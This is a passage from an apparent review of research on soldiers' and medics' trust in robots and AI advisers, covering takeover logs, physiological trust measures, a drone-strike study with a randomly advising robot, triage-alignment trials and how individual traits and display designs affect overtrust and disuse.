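Soldiers can't fill in a questionnaire during a fight, so ARL has looked for signs of trust in data that a vehicle can record as it moves. The obvious sign is how often the operator takes over from the automatic mode and how long he keeps control. The Wingman displays logged and timed every button press for this purpose. *I can assure you [...] that it's going to be all right* (2017), a survey of ways machines can influence people's trust, describes an experiment that measured trust by how long a robot spent at each level of autonomy. The survey recommends focusing on behaviour, because a change in someone's feeling of trust may not change what they do.

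These records measure dependence, which can change while trust stays the same. At Fort Carson, the Army limited the robotic vehicles' speed in automatic mode for safety. If the limit were 10 kilometres an hour and an operator could drive at 20, covering 500 metres would take three minutes in automatic mode and a minute and a half by hand. Even an operator who trusted the vehicle completely might then take the controls. At Fort Benning, the crews could not use the automatic aiming, so the gunners' long spells of manual control are not evidence of whether they would have trusted it. The operators who had too little to do might have taken over just to keep busy.

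The stakes also affect whether people rely on a machine. In *Flight Testing an Optionally Piloted Aircraft*, a case study with Canadian military co-authors, Wang, Hou and colleagues (2025) consider changes in the threshold of trust as well as in trust itself. For example, a pilot might let an aircraft fly itself at altitude but take the controls close to the ground, where an error leaves no time to recover, even if he trusts the aircraft just as much.

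A takeover also makes it impossible to see what the vehicle would have done by itself. Suppose an operator takes over on 10 of 50 stretches of road, and the vehicle fails on one of the other 40. He may have judged well and prevented nine or ten failures. Or the vehicle might have managed all 10 stretches by itself, in which case his takeovers were disuse. The log would be the same in both cases, so it can't show which one occurred.

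Wingman's simulator ran the same software as the real vehicle, so researchers could use it to check whether each takeover was needed. They could return to the moment of the takeover and let the software continue with nobody intervening. They could also check whether a takeover was needed at the times when the operator left the vehicle alone. Together, these checks would give the four outcomes needed to judge calibration, at least for driving problems that the simulator reproduces.

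### Heart rate, pupils and words

Physiological signals are attractive as measures of trust because they can be recorded even when a soldier isn't using the controls. Crowell, Forster and colleagues (2023), in *Potential Indicators of Team Trust*, looked for useful signals in data from an earlier ARL study of crew size and technology aids. In that study, soldiers carried out typical armoured missions in a simulator for the Army's planned combat vehicle. The researchers compared about 300 physiological and behavioural variables with answers to three trust questionnaires.

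Heart rate, heart rate variability and breathing rate correlated with both trust in other people and trust in the automation. Some measures of pupil size and speech also correlated with each kind of trust, but the measures were different for each. Soldiers' trust in one another was related to how much they said and how positive their language was. Their trust in the automation was related to how descriptive their speech was, which the researchers assessed by counting adjectives. They excluded "red" from the count, presumably because it had a special meaning in the missions. An automatic monitor of soldiers' speech would need many such adjustments.

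Even if none of the 300 variables were related to trust, about 15 would correlate with any one trust score by chance at the usual 0.05 threshold. Crowell and colleagues call their analysis exploratory. It can suggest what to test next but can't confirm that a particular signal indicates trust.

The signals can also change for reasons other than trust. Two people controlling the same vehicle may have similar changes in pupil size because they trust each other, or because they are looking at equally bright screens when the same things happen. Heart rate was related to answers to the familiarity item on Jian's questionnaire, but this may be because soldiers become calmer as they get used to a machine.

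The models that combined these signals probably perform less well than their results suggest. One classified soldiers' wariness of the system as high or low without error, but the researchers had built it from signals they already knew correlated with wariness in the same data, so a close fit was to be expected. Crowell and colleagues ran a fairer test of a neural network that estimated trust from workload, using data that played no part in building it. Its predictions had an error of 28 percent. To know whether that is useful, one would have to compare it with the error from always guessing the average.

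The data also could not show whether a model tracks trust from minute to minute, because the soldiers answered the questionnaires only after each session. If a soldier lost trust in the vehicle halfway through a mission and regained it before the end, the final rating might show no change, and a model that correctly detected the dip would appear to be wrong.

ARL's long-term aim is a system that intervenes when trust becomes too low or too high. Like the trust management that Webb and Hunt propose, it would also need data on how well the machine is working. If a gunner's trust falls sharply and the weapon has just started to jump, as it did at Fort Benning, the system should warn the rest of the crew without trying to restore his trust. If the weapon is working, the system might reassure him. However, the crew would have less need for the gunner's caution if the machine could always detect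 its own faults.

Crowell and colleagues plan experiments that raise and lower trust to check whether the signals change with it. The most informative design would also vary workload separately, because a heart rate that rises when a mission gets harder, whether or not the robot is reliable, indicates strain rather than distrust.

### Two weeks with a mixed formation

A more recent ARL study, dated 30 September 2026, examined a formation with aircraft instead of a vehicle crew. Military Times' *How autonomous weapons are changing the way brigades fight* (2026) reports that 13 soldiers in a two-week simulation operated a crewed control vehicle, two robotic combat vehicles, an aircraft of the Army's planned next generation, and shared "launched effects", small drones released from a larger vehicle or aircraft. People controlled the opposing force, so the enemy could react to what the soldiers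 did.

According to Military Times, the soldiers adapted quickly and developed effective ways of coordinating. Their ratings of their own workload stayed stable as the missions became more complex. The results reported in the article include no measurement of trust.

The stable workload is encouraging, since a formation that exhausted its soldiers would be useless. But two weeks of practice could have offset the added complexity. Soldiers who began with the hardest mission might have found it much more demanding, and a unit in combat may not get two weeks to work up to it.

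Workload can also stay level because people check less. Suppose a soldier receives 10 route proposals an hour in an early mission and checks them all. In a later mission he receives 20, checks 10 and accepts the rest. His workload would hardly change, but if one proposal in 10 is wrong, he would let about one error an hour through unexamined. His workload rating would also stay level if the software had become easier to use and he could check 20 proposals with the effort that 10 had taken before. To tell overtrust from skill, researchers would need to know which proposals were wrong and what the soldiers did with them.

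Another ARL study, on robotic reconnaissance and screening, lists trust between soldiers and robots as a topic that needs more research, along with communications, shared understanding and cognitive load. These problems are connected because a crew that loses contact with a reconnaissance robot can't read its status or take over the controls, so the soldiers have to decide before it leaves how much to rely on it to act alone. The Wingman crews at Fort Benning said that lost connections damaged their trust, even though no one there was trying to jam the signal.

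## Machine advice on killing and on triage

In most of the experiments so far, a wrong decision led to a detour, a missed target or a few lost minutes. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) reminded participants that their mistakes could kill children. Participants played the operator of an armed drone. A robot told them whether it agreed with their identification of each target, but they did not know that its opinions were random.

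### A robot that guessed

Each participant completed 12 trials. In each trial, eight images appeared for 0.65 seconds apiece, four with a symbol for enemies and four with a symbol for civilian allies. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to recall the symbol and rate their confidence. The robot agreed half the time and disagreed half the time, regardless of whether the answer was right. The participant then answered again and decided whether to fire a missile, without ever being told whether their answers were right.

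The first experiment used a university sample, and the second recruited people online.

| | Experiment 1 (135 people) | Experiment 2 (423 people) |
|---|---|---|
| First identification correct | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Changed it after the robot agreed | 1.2% | 2.2% |
| Changed it after the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Final identification correct after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |
| Fired or withdrew contrary to the first identification after the robot disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |

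A robot that answers at random is right half the time overall, but much less often when it contradicts someone who is usually right. In the first experiment, the robot was right in only about 28 percent of its disagreements with participants. Across all trials, participants' final accuracy was about 63 percent, nine points lower than their accuracy alone. They did have some sense of when to hold firm, since the published figures imply that when the robot disagreed, they gave up 53 percent of their right answers and 72 percent of their wrong ones.

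The figures for the second experiment are less consistent. If people had changed right and wrong answers equally often, about 45 percent of their final answers would have been right when the robot disagreed. Holbrook and colleagues report that people changed right answers less often than wrong ones, so the figure should be above 45 percent, but they give 41. Perhaps first answers happened to be unusually accurate on the trials where the robot disagreed. Accuracy surely fell, but maybe by less than the reported 24 points.

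People who changed their answers had been less confident in them than people who kept theirs (49 versus 66 on a scale from 0 to 100 in the first experiment). After changing, their confidence did not rise in the first experiment and rose only four points in the second, so many participants accepted the robot's answer while still doubting it. Participants were less likely to change from "civilian" to "enemy" than from "enemy" to "civilian", which suggests some reluctance to kill even in a simulation.

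### Talking like a person

In the first experiment, 66 people had a life-sized humanoid robot in the room and 69 saw the same robot on a screen. This made no difference to how often they changed their answers.

The second experiment compared three virtual robots. When the robot disagreed, people changed 67.9 percent of their identifications if it was a humanoid that talked and gestured, 68.9 percent if it was a plain machine that had a camera and talked in the same way, and 65.1 percent if the plain machine gave its verdicts only as text. The talking robots' advantage over the text-only one was statistically significant but small. The talking machine was as persuasive as the humanoid, so conversation probably mattered more than a human shape.

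Participants who rated the robot as more intelligent changed their answers more often. Holbrook and colleagues take this as a sign that people trusted the robot's competence and were not merely conforming. But participants gave the ratings after the task, so some may have rated the robot highly because they had already gone along with it.

### What random advice proves

The robot's advice was worthless, so any trust in it was overtrust, but changing an answer because of it was not always unreasonable. Someone who thinks the robot is right more often than he is should change his answer whenever they disagree, unless he is unusually sure. In the second experiment, participants rated the robot's ability at the task at 3.8 out of 5 and their own at 2.9. Their mistake was believing that the robot was better at the task, and they had little chance to correct that belief.

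Holbrook and colleagues argue that participants might have inferred that the robot was faulty, because it said it could make mistakes and then disagreed with them half the time. That was weak evidence of a fault. A robot that was right 90 percent of the time would disagree with a person who was right 72 percent of the time on about 4 trials in 12, while the random robot disagreed on about 6. Participants who noticed the two extra disagreements could just as well have blamed their own memory.

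The experiments show that people will often let a machine of unknown quality overrule them, even when they imagine that lives depend on the answer. They don't show that people would keep deferring after seeing the machine fail. Dzindolet and colleagues' students, who did see their aid's errors, came to distrust even a good aid. Holbrook and colleagues didn't include an accurate robot or a human adviser, so their results can't show whether people would defer less to random advice than to good advice, or less to a person than to a machine.

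Holbrook and colleagues suggest making people deliberate before they receive advice, or giving advice only on request. But their participants had already answered, with no time limit, before the robot spoke, so deliberation alone may achieve little. The researchers also acknowledge that the task does not resemble real target identification and call for tests with military personnel.

### Orders to a tank gunner

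A pilot study from a class project at the University of Virginia did include a human adviser. In *To Shoot or Not to Shoot?*, Camacho, Bolton and colleagues (2023) had 14 people act as a tank gunner: five students, five trainee officers and four serving soldiers. Each received 18 orders from a person, 18 from a small humanoid robot and 18 from a computer voice, and decided whether to fire on armed robots or drones. The researchers warned them that some orders might be wrong.

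Participants made the right decision 93 to 97 percent of the time, whichever of the three sources gave the order. They depended less on advice than Holbrook and colleagues' participants because they did not have to recall a symbol that had vanished. Scores this high leave little room for differences between the sources to appear. Soldiers averaged 17.3 correct decisions out of 18 and students 16.8, a statistically significant gap (p = 0.026) of half a decision.

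The paper reports accuracy but not how often people obeyed wrong orders, although its title describes a study of compliance. Its evidence on behaviour is anecdotal. Most students fired without listening to the full order. Soldiers waited for it, and some said aloud that they should not shoot and then shot anyway. They may have been obeying the order or just clicking too quickly.

The robot's speech recognition got the cue wrong on 96 of 252 missions, so its results partly reflect these errors. The workload results are unusable because the abstract reports the robot's score as the lowest and the results section reports it as the highest. Camacho and colleagues call for a larger study.

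### Soldiers' lives or civilians' lives

A longer study, *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025), gives a better comparison of human and robot advisers. In it, 62 US military cadets spent three months on command exercises, 41 with a humanoid robot as adviser and 21 with a human. The cadets then had to choose between soldiers and civilians in an imaginary war. Their five options ranged from sacrificing all the soldiers, with about 6 million deaths in total, to sacrificing all the civilians, with about 4 million.

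After the cadets had chosen, the adviser recommended minimizing total deaths, which meant sacrificing the civilians. Thirty cadets changed their answers: 20 of the 41 advised by the robot and 10 of the 21 advised by the human. The adviser then recommended protecting the civilians instead, and 28 of the 30 changed again, 16 of them back to their original answers.

With groups of this size, one adviser could have swayed as many as 25 percentage points more cadets than the other, even though the two look equally persuasive. Tossell and colleagues also had no group that answered repeatedly without advice, so some cadets may have changed their answers just because they were asked again.

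The cadets' changes of mind can't count as overtrust the way changes in the drone task did. The drone's target had carried one symbol or the other, so participants could be wrong to follow the robot. But reasonable people disagree about how many soldiers to risk for how many civilians, and no later report from the battlefield would settle the question.

### Delegating triage

Medics face smaller versions of this problem when they have more casualties than they can treat at once. *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* (2024) describes triage as a field where there is often no right answer, and labels the choices in its test scenarios by traits such as risk aversion. In the Moment, a programme run by the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), tests whether people are more willing to delegate such decisions to a machine that shares their priorities. DARPA (2022) announced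 a first phase on triage in small units and a second on mass casualties.

The American trials with medics measured four priorities. "Merit focus" is how far a medic ranks patients by their moral responsibility for what happened, and "affiliation focus" is how far he favours people close to his own unit. The other two concern his own safety and whether he looks for more casualties or stays with the ones he has.

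*Ethical, Explainable AI in Action*, by Kitware, one of the contractors, explains how the company's software matches its choices to a medic's priorities. A language model rates how strongly each option expresses each priority, and a formula picks the option closest to the medic's own scores. Suppose a medic scores 0.8 for affiliation focus and 0.3 for merit focus, on scales from 0 to 1. Two casualties have similar injuries: a soldier from the medic's unit who caused the crash, and a civilian bystander. If the model rates treating the soldier first at 0.9 and 0.1, that option is 0.22 away from the medic's scores. If it rates treating the civilian first at 0.1 and 0.9, that option is 0.92 away. The software therefore picks treating the soldier first, though it would pick the civilian for a medic who scored 0.2 and 0.9.

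### What the American trials found

*AI Trust and Alignment in High-Stakes Decision-Making Environments* (Smith, Bedoya and colleagues, 2025) reports a pilot with 263 civilians who had no medical training. Participants made triage decisions, then rated their trust in a simulated decision-maker that had made the same choice or the opposite one in a similar case. The odds of a higher trust rating were 1.87 times as great when the choices matched (p = 0.02). Some of this effect comes from the trust survey itself, which included statements about whether the decision-maker approached decisions as the participant did.

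Explanations had no significant effect. Compared with no explanation, a displayed one multiplied the estimated odds of a higher rating by about 1.5 when the person and the machine made different choices, and by 1.1 when their choices matched. These estimates run counter to Smith and colleagues' conclusion that explanations helped most when people already agreed with the machine.

In *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, McVay, de Visser and colleagues studied 64 US military medical staff, mostly combat medics. They first measured each person's priorities, then presented decisions by AI systems that matched those priorities closely, matched them poorly, or were not designed to match them. Trust rose with the match, but the correlation was only about 0.22, so the match accounted for about 5 percent of the variation in trust. When participants had to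 choose between the matched system and an unmatched baseline, they chose the matched one 85 percent of the time.

The 85 percent equals the programme's target for its second phase, up from 60, according to Kitware. It measures preference between two machines. A medic who would rather keep the decision himself still had to pick one, so the figure is weak evidence of how many would delegate the decision for a real casualty.

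### British medics who thought they were judging a colleague

The Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), a British government agency, used DARPA's equipment and methods in trials at Colchester and Brize Norton in October 2025. According to Dstl's *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield*, published in March 2026, researchers measured medics' priorities in desktop scenarios and then in virtual reality. The priorities included merit focus, affiliation focus, and the weight a medic gave to the length and quality of life a patient could expect. An AI system then imitated a lead medic whose priorities matched the participant's or differed from them. Participants, who learned only afterwards that the "medic" was an AI, reviewed its decisions and said whether they would trust it enough to delegate.

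Concealing the AI keeps opinions about machines out of the comparison, so if medics preferred the matched "medic", it would be because of its decisions. But they would believe they were delegating to a colleague, and might refuse the same decisions from a machine. Researchers could test this by showing identical decisions to two groups and telling only one group that an AI had made them.

Dstl does not report any results or how many medics took part, and no results from the British trials seem to have appeared since. For the American work, *Alignment in Decision-Making Attributes Predicts Trust and Delegation to AI Systems* (2025), a journal article on decisions such as triage, states the same conclusion in its title.

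### Shared priorities and accuracy

A medic can trust a machine because it gets the facts right, or because it would weigh them as he does. Records can test the first kind of trust. For example, if the machine diagnoses internal bleeding, a surgeon will find out whether the diagnosis was right. But patients' outcomes cannot show which of two equally injured people the medic should have treated first, so researchers can only compare the machine's choice with what this medic, or some other trusted person, would have done. The second kind of trust is calibrated if medics trust the machine more when its choices match that person's more closely, and the correlation of 0.22 suggests that they did so only loosely.

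Real triage includes some decisions that have a medical answer and others that depend on priorities. Suppose machine A is right in 80 percent of the first kind and matches the medic in 90 percent of the second, and that the figures for machine B are 90 percent and 50 percent.

| Cases out of 100 that turn on priorities | Decisions the medic would endorse: machine A | Decisions the medic would endorse: machine B |
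|---|---|---|
| 10 | 81 | 86 |
| 20 | 82 | 82 |
| 30 | 83 | 78 |

A medic who saw only cases about priorities would choose machine A every time, even for a unit where nine cases in ten have a medical answer. The table also counts every unwelcome decision equally, although a missed haemorrhage may kill someone who could have lived, while a different ranking of equal casualties is only a choice that another good medic might make. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) notes more generally that people routinely delegate to doctors and financial advisers whose values differ somewhat from theirs. It treats rational delegation as a balance between shared values, accuracy and what the agent can do.

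A machine's agreement can also mislead people about its accuracy. In Holbrook and colleagues' first experiment, participants' confidence rose by 16 points when the robot agreed with them, even though it agreed at random. A medic who repeatedly sees a machine make the same choices he would may start to believe it can also spot a collapsed lung.

People can also make the same choice for different reasons. Two medics may both treat a civilian before a soldier, one because the civilian has longer to live and the other because the soldier started the fight. They will disagree when the civilian is old. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) separated agreement on values from agreement on decisions, using eight everyday dilemmas and 121 British and American adults. When choosing an AI adviser to consult, participants most often (40 percent) picked one that argued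 from their own values but recommended the opposite decision. For new tasks, their preferences shifted towards an adviser that matched them on both.

Matching software closely to a medic's preferences may be undesirable in any case. The First Geneva Convention lets medics rank wounded soldiers only by urgent medical need. When needs are equal, something else has to break the tie, but software set to a medic's strong preference for his own unit might apply that preference when needs are unequal too. That medic would probably trust the software more, but his trust would not mean the advice was better, as with the Michigan software that learned its partner's priorities.

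Park and colleagues also let participants choose no adviser. Participants did so in 12 percent of choices when the task was to consult an adviser, and in 38 percent when the AI would act on their behalf. Adding the option "I would decide this myself" to the triage trials would directly measure medics' willingness to delegate.

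## Differences between individuals in trust and dependence

People who work with the same machine can treat it very differently. In Schuler and Yang's drone task, some students came to follow nearly every alarm without checking, while others did so for almost none. If an army could identify such people in advance with a questionnaire, it could choose or train its robot operators accordingly. But most studies of traits have compared them with ratings of trust, so researchers know much less about which traits lead people to accept a machine's errors or reject its good advice.

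### Propensity to trust automation

Some people are more willing than others to trust a machine they know little about, a trait called propensity to trust automation. In the Dutch house search, Kox and colleagues measured this trait by having the 65 soldiers rate five statements from 1 to 5. One statement was "I think it's a good idea to rely on automated agents for help." Soldiers with higher scores trusted the drone more at the first rating, before it made its mistake. The correlation was 0.40 for the drone that stated its certainty and 0.28 for the one that didn't.

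Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one measure that the other accounts for. The other figures below can also be calculated from the correlations, if both scores roughly follow a bell curve.

| | Correlation of 0.28 | Correlation of 0.40 |
|---|---|---|
| Variation in trust that propensity accounts for | 8% | 16% |
| Reduction in the typical error when predicting a soldier's trust | 4% | 8% |
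| How often the higher scorer of two soldiers trusts the drone more | 59% | 63% |
| Range of true correlations compatible with the data (95% interval) | 0.04 to 0.49 | 0.17 to 0.59 |

The questionnaire would identify the more trusting of two soldiers 59 to 63 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. The two intervals overlap too much to show whether propensity to trust mattered more for one drone than for the other. Kox and colleagues report correlations only with initial trust, so their results don't show whether propensity affected how far trust fell or recovered. They did not measure traits in the civilians.

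Propensity to trust probably matters most at the start. *Trusting Robocop*, a study of trust in an autonomous security robot, cites research showing that propensity has the strongest effect when people have little other information. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026), people estimated an AI's accuracy on a scale from 0 to 100 before seeing any results. Each extra point on a five-point propensity scale went with an estimate about 8 points higher.

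Experience should narrow that gap. One soldier might expect a machine to be right 85 percent of the time and another 68 percent. If each gives his expectation as much weight as ten observed decisions, their estimates would be 81 and 78 percent after both have watched the machine get 32 of 40 decisions right. The estimates would converge like this only if the soldiers find out which decisions were right.

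The evidence that propensity to trust affects behaviour is weaker. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) reports that earlier studies found no link between propensity to trust and dependence on an AI's advice. Those studies may have missed a small effect. *Transparent systems, opaque results* found a correlation of 0.45 between trust and acceptance. If propensity affects acceptance only through trust, even the higher Dutch correlation of 0.40 between propensity and trust implies a correlation of only 0.18 (0.40 × 0.45) between propensity and acceptance. Researchers would need about 240 people for an 80 percent chance of detecting it. They would also have to find out whether the extra advice that trusting people accept is right.

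### A robot that judges objects or people

Lin, Panganiban and colleagues (2022), in *Trust in the Danger Zone*, tested several other traits in one experiment. They had 118 psychology students each play a soldier travelling ahead of a motorcade with a robot and stopping at 24 simulated street scenes. After about 20 seconds at each scene, the robot reported in text that the area was safe or threatening. The students then rated, from 1 to 5, how confident they were in this assessment and how likely they were to act on the robot's recommendation. The two ratings correlated at 0.94, so Lin and colleagues averaged them into one trust score.

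The scenes ranged from new buildings with one suspicious object to broken windows, smoke and people who looked ready to riot. The robot labeled seven of the eight least dangerous-looking scenes safe and seven of the eight most dangerous-looking ones threatening. It labeled four of the eight in between safe and the other four threatening.

For half of the students, the robot cited physical evidence, such as traces of chemicals or a weapon shape in an X-ray image. For the other half, it used signs such as breathing, posture and speech to judge people's emotions and intentions. Lin and colleagues expected the physical evidence to make students see the robot as an advanced tool, and the psychological judgments to make them see it as a teammate.

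The kind of evidence had little effect on trust, accounting for 0.3 percent of the variation. Trust depended more on whether the robot's verdict fitted the scene, averaging about 4 when it did and 2.5 when it didn't. Students trusted physical evidence more only when the robot reported a threat in a scene that looked safe. There was just one such scene, a bus stop outside some offices, where the robot reported either an X-ray image of a weapon or agitated speech that the student could not hear. The difference may therefore be due to that one pair of messages.

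The messages may also have been too weak to change how students thought of the robot. When students rated on a five-point scale how much the robot was making psychological judgments, the two groups' averages differed by only 0.4 points. Because both groups received explanations, the experiment can't show how either kind of explanation compares with none.

### Expecting perfection and disliking robots

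Lin and colleagues measured expectations of machines with the eight-statement Perfect Automation Schema scale. Some statements measure high expectations of automation, and others measure all-or-none thinking, the belief that a machine either works perfectly or is useless. The 14-item Negative Attitudes toward Robots Scale measures discomfort with interacting with robots, with their social influence and with emotional interactions. Two more questionnaires measured willingness to rely on a robot partner and confidence in robots in 20 written security scenarios.

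The table gives each trait's correlation with the trust score. An asterisk marks a correlation that differs significantly from zero.

| Trait | Robot cites physical evidence | Robot judges people |
|---|---|---|
| High expectations of automation | −0.20 | 0.06 |
| All-or-none thinking | −0.41* | −0.14 |
| Negative attitude to interacting with robots | −0.21 | −0.38* |
| Willingness to rely on a robot partner | 0.07 | 0.44* |
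| Confidence in robots that use physical evidence | 0.11 | 0.45* |
| Confidence in robots that judge people | −0.10 | 0.42* |

Dzindolet and colleagues argue that people reject good aids because they expect machines to be nearly perfect, and all-or-none thinking fits that explanation. Across the whole sample, all-or-none thinking had a correlation of −0.27 with trust, which accounts for about 7 percent of the variation. Its correlation with the trust questionnaire that students filled in afterwards was only −0.09. Nobody told the students when the robot was wrong, so the experiment did not test whether all-or-none thinkers lose more trust after an error.

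High expectations alone had almost no correlation with trust. Lin and colleagues write in one sentence that high expectations significantly lowered trust in the robot that cited physical evidence, but their published correlations link the lower trust to all-or-none thinking instead. Earlier work they cite, which included fighter pilots, found more trust among people with high expectations, but they give no separate figure for the pilots.

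A negative attitude to interacting with robots predicted lower trust more consistently, with correlations of −0.29 for the trust score and −0.31 for the later questionnaire. Anxiety does not seem to explain the link. Among students whose robot judged people, the link remained about as strong after Lin and colleagues controlled for how anxious and threatened each student felt. They did not test this in soldiers.

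The correlations differed significantly between the two robots only for the last three traits in the table. Lin and colleagues had predicted this difference for confidence in robots that judge people, and a regression that included several traits confirmed it. They had expected the other two traits to matter more when the robot cited physical evidence, but found the opposite. The results therefore only partly support the idea that people switch between viewing a robot as a "tool" and as a "teammate".

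The last two correlations in the right-hand column are also less impressive than they look, because the questionnaire was much like the task. Students who said they would be confident in a robot's analysis of a written scenario later said they were confident in a robot's analysis of a simulated one. This similarity can't be the whole explanation, because confidence in robots that use physical evidence barely predicted trust in a robot that used it.

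The 12 trait scores and the kind of evidence together accounted for 27 percent of the variation in trust. In a sample this size, 13 predictors unrelated to trust would account for about 11 percent by chance. The usual correction for this reduces the 27 percent to about 18 percent.

These figures don't show who trusted the robot wrongly, because the researchers never specified whether its verdicts were right. A student who doubted it may have been overly suspicious or may have had good judgment.

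### Personality

*Is trust in artificial intelligence systems related to user personality* distinguishes specific traits, such as propensity to trust, from broad traits, which psychologists usually describe with the "Big Five": openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Kox and colleagues measured all five in the Dutch soldiers with a short questionnaire. The only significant personality correlation they reported was 0.28, between extraversion and initial trust in the drone that did not state its certainty.

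With five traits and two drones, at least one of the ten correlations would be significant by chance up to about 40 percent of the time, so one result with p = 0.03 is weak evidence.

Other research on extraversion has produced conflicting results. *Trusting Robocop* cites a study that linked extraversion to trust in automation, particularly early on, but Lin and colleagues mention that a similar result with robots failed to replicate. *Supporting Cognition With Modern Technology* summarises research on automated driving, in which one study found less trust among extraverts. Another found that extraverts trusted other people more, and that people who trusted others more also trusted automated driving more.

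The same review describes one of the few links between personality and behaviour. People who scored higher on openness trusted automated driving less, and in a simulator they checked it more often and took over earlier and for longer. These findings don't show whether the takeovers were necessary. Another study found no relationship between openness and trust.

Questions about technology are probably more useful than questions about personality. In *Propensity to trust shapes perceptions of comforting touch*, 152 people judged humans and a robot. Those more inclined to trust technology rated the robot more trustworthy, while those more inclined to trust people gave higher ratings to the humans.

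### Spatial ability, video games and military service

In the first ASM experiment, Boyce and colleagues tested spatial ability with 24 puzzles in which students had to find two rotated copies of a figure among four drawings. They also asked how often students played video games and counted daily or weekly players as frequent gamers. They state that individual differences had no significant effects, but they base this largely on a test of whether the three display groups had similar trait scores. The groups' scores were similar, which is reassuring about the random assignment but doesn't show whether gamers trusted the robot more.

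Boyce and colleagues also added the traits one at a time to their analysis of how trust changed. Including gaming experience lowered the p-value for the difference between displays from 0.045 to 0.018, which hints that gaming was related to trust. They don't report the size or direction of the relationship. With 45 students, they would have missed a true correlation of 0.28 about half the time.

Some evidence on gaming comes from soldiers, but it concerns skill rather than trust. Boyce and colleagues cite a 2011 field study by Oron-Gilad, Redden and Minkov, in which gaming experience correlated with soldiers' performance on an active task with a robot display but not on a passive one. They also cite a 2013 study that found no significant link between spatial ability and performance when people only watched a robot's video. The students in Boyce and colleagues' own experiment also only watched,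 so traits that help someone steer a robot were unlikely to affect the results.

Soldiers may be more trusting of one another than civilians are, but no more trusting of machines. Kox and colleagues cite research in which soldiers were more cooperative and trusting than civilians, yet the soldiers in their own study began with slightly less trust in the drone than the civilians did. The two groups also differed in age and sex, so this is a poor estimate of the effect of military service. They don't compare ranks. A comparison of privates with sergeants would also have to account for age and experience with similar machines, which may matter more than rank.

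### Splitting a small sample in half

Researchers often divide participants at the median score and compare the "low" and "high" halves, as Chen and Terrence did when they found that attentional control affected how students coped with different types of alarm. This groups someone just above the median with the highest scorer rather than with someone just below the median. With bell-shaped scores, the split reduces a correlation of 0.40 to about 0.32 and loses about as much precision as discarding a third of the participants.

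The problem is worse when researchers look for an effect that reverses between conditions. An experiment might divide 24 people into four groups of six, with low and high scorers on a trait for each of two alarm types. The performance gap between low and high scorers would have to differ by about 1.7 standard deviations between the alarm types for that difference to be statistically significant. If the trait correlated with performance at 0.28 for one alarm type and −0.28 for the other, the true difference would be about 0.9 standard deviations. Only about one in six such experiments would detect it, and in each of those the estimated effect would be almost twice its true size or larger.

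Researchers can avoid part of this problem by keeping the full range of scores, as Lin and colleagues did in their regressions, but they still need enough participants.

### Choosing operators

Lin and colleagues suggest choosing operators with moderate propensity scores, to exclude people who strongly tend to trust robots too much or too little. The higher Dutch correlation can be used to estimate roughly how well this would work. Suppose an army wants to exclude the 10 soldiers in every 100 who would trust a drone most, so it turns away the 20 with the highest scores.

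| | Turned away | Kept |
|---|---|---|
| The 10 who would trust the drone most | about 4 | about 6 |
| The other 90 | about 16 | about 74 |

Turning away 20 soldiers at random would remove 2 of the 10 very trusting ones. Using the questionnaire to choose the 20 would remove 4, but the other 6 would stay in the job and the army would lose 16 soldiers who were not very trusting. Candidates who want the job could also work out which answers to give.

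An army that selected soldiers by their average trust might choose the wrong people, even if it measured that trust perfectly. Soldier A and Soldier B, in the example at the start, both accepted 80 percent of the robot's advice, but only A could tell good advice from bad. An army could instead give candidates a practice mission in which the robot makes known errors, and count how much right and wrong advice each candidate accepts. This would take longer than a questionnaire, but it would measure the skill the job requires.

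### Training and displays for different people

Lin and colleagues also propose adapting training to each person, stressing the robot's weaknesses to people who tend to trust it too much and its strengths to those who trust it too little. They did not test this or find out how easily such attitudes change. Ordinary practice with feedback may achieve much of the same effect, because it brings both groups' expectations closer to the robot's actual performance. An experiment would need to show that tailored training improves decisions more than the same number of hours of ordinary practice.

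Their experiment gives some indirect evidence about tailored displays, since the type of message mattered more to some students than to others. The correlations imply that a student whose confidence in robots that judge people is one standard deviation above average would trust such a robot about half a standard deviation more than one that cites physical evidence. That is roughly a quarter of a point on the five-point scale, compared with a difference of 1.5 points between verdicts that fitted the scene and verdicts that did not.

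For people who tend to trust too much, Lin and colleagues suggest a display that emphasises that the robot is a machine and can fail. For people with a low opinion of robot teammates, the display might show more about the robot's computing ability or good intentions. Kox and colleagues suggest that a drone could adjust how much it explains and how much regret it expresses to suit the person, but they did not test such a drone.

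Tailoring the robot's display to each soldier could mislead them. If the robot has judged a crowd by its posture, a display that mentions only chemical sensors would misrepresent the evidence, even if it brought a sceptic's trust to a better level. Two soldiers in the same squad might also form different impressions of the same robot and disagree about whether to follow it. It would be safer to give everyone the same facts and error rates, and adapt only the order, wording or amount of detail.

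## Which designs reduced overtrust and which reduced disuse

Questionnaires are poor at identifying the soldiers who will trust a robot wrongly, so it matters whether a design can improve decisions for nearly everyone. The experiments so far have tested seven features that a designer can add or adjust. In the table, "stated reliability" means a single figure for a machine's general record, and "displayed uncertainty" means the doubt shown about a particular piece of advice.

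| Feature | Acceptance of wrong advice | Rejection of right advice | Trust ratings | Who took part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated reliability | Not counted, but people adjusted their readiness to shoot more appropriately | Not counted | Higher in the mine-detection task | 24 students; 70 adults from a university |
| Alarm threshold | No setting reduced it for everyone | People answered true alarms faster when there were no false ones | No clear effect | Students, student pilots and adults from a university |
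| Displayed reasoning | Fell in one of two RoboLeader experiments, and with a full set of sensor readings | Fell only with the sensor readings | Mixed | 120 students and local people; online workers |
| Predicted outcome | Choices improved in IMPACT, but the display added uncertainty too | As for wrong advice | Rose | IMPACT participants; 60 university participants |
| Displayed uncertainty | Fell in the building searches | Fell in the building searches, but not in an Australian test | Rose for some machines | Online workers; 61 military college students; 65 Dutch soldiers and 64 civilians |
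| Explanation of an error | Dependence on poor aids rose | Dependence on good aids rose | Rose | Students |
| Apology | No effect on decisions when a robot admitted its errors | As for wrong advice | Rose in civilians, unclear in soldiers | 65 Dutch soldiers and 64 civilians; 61 military college students; 66 people, mostly students |

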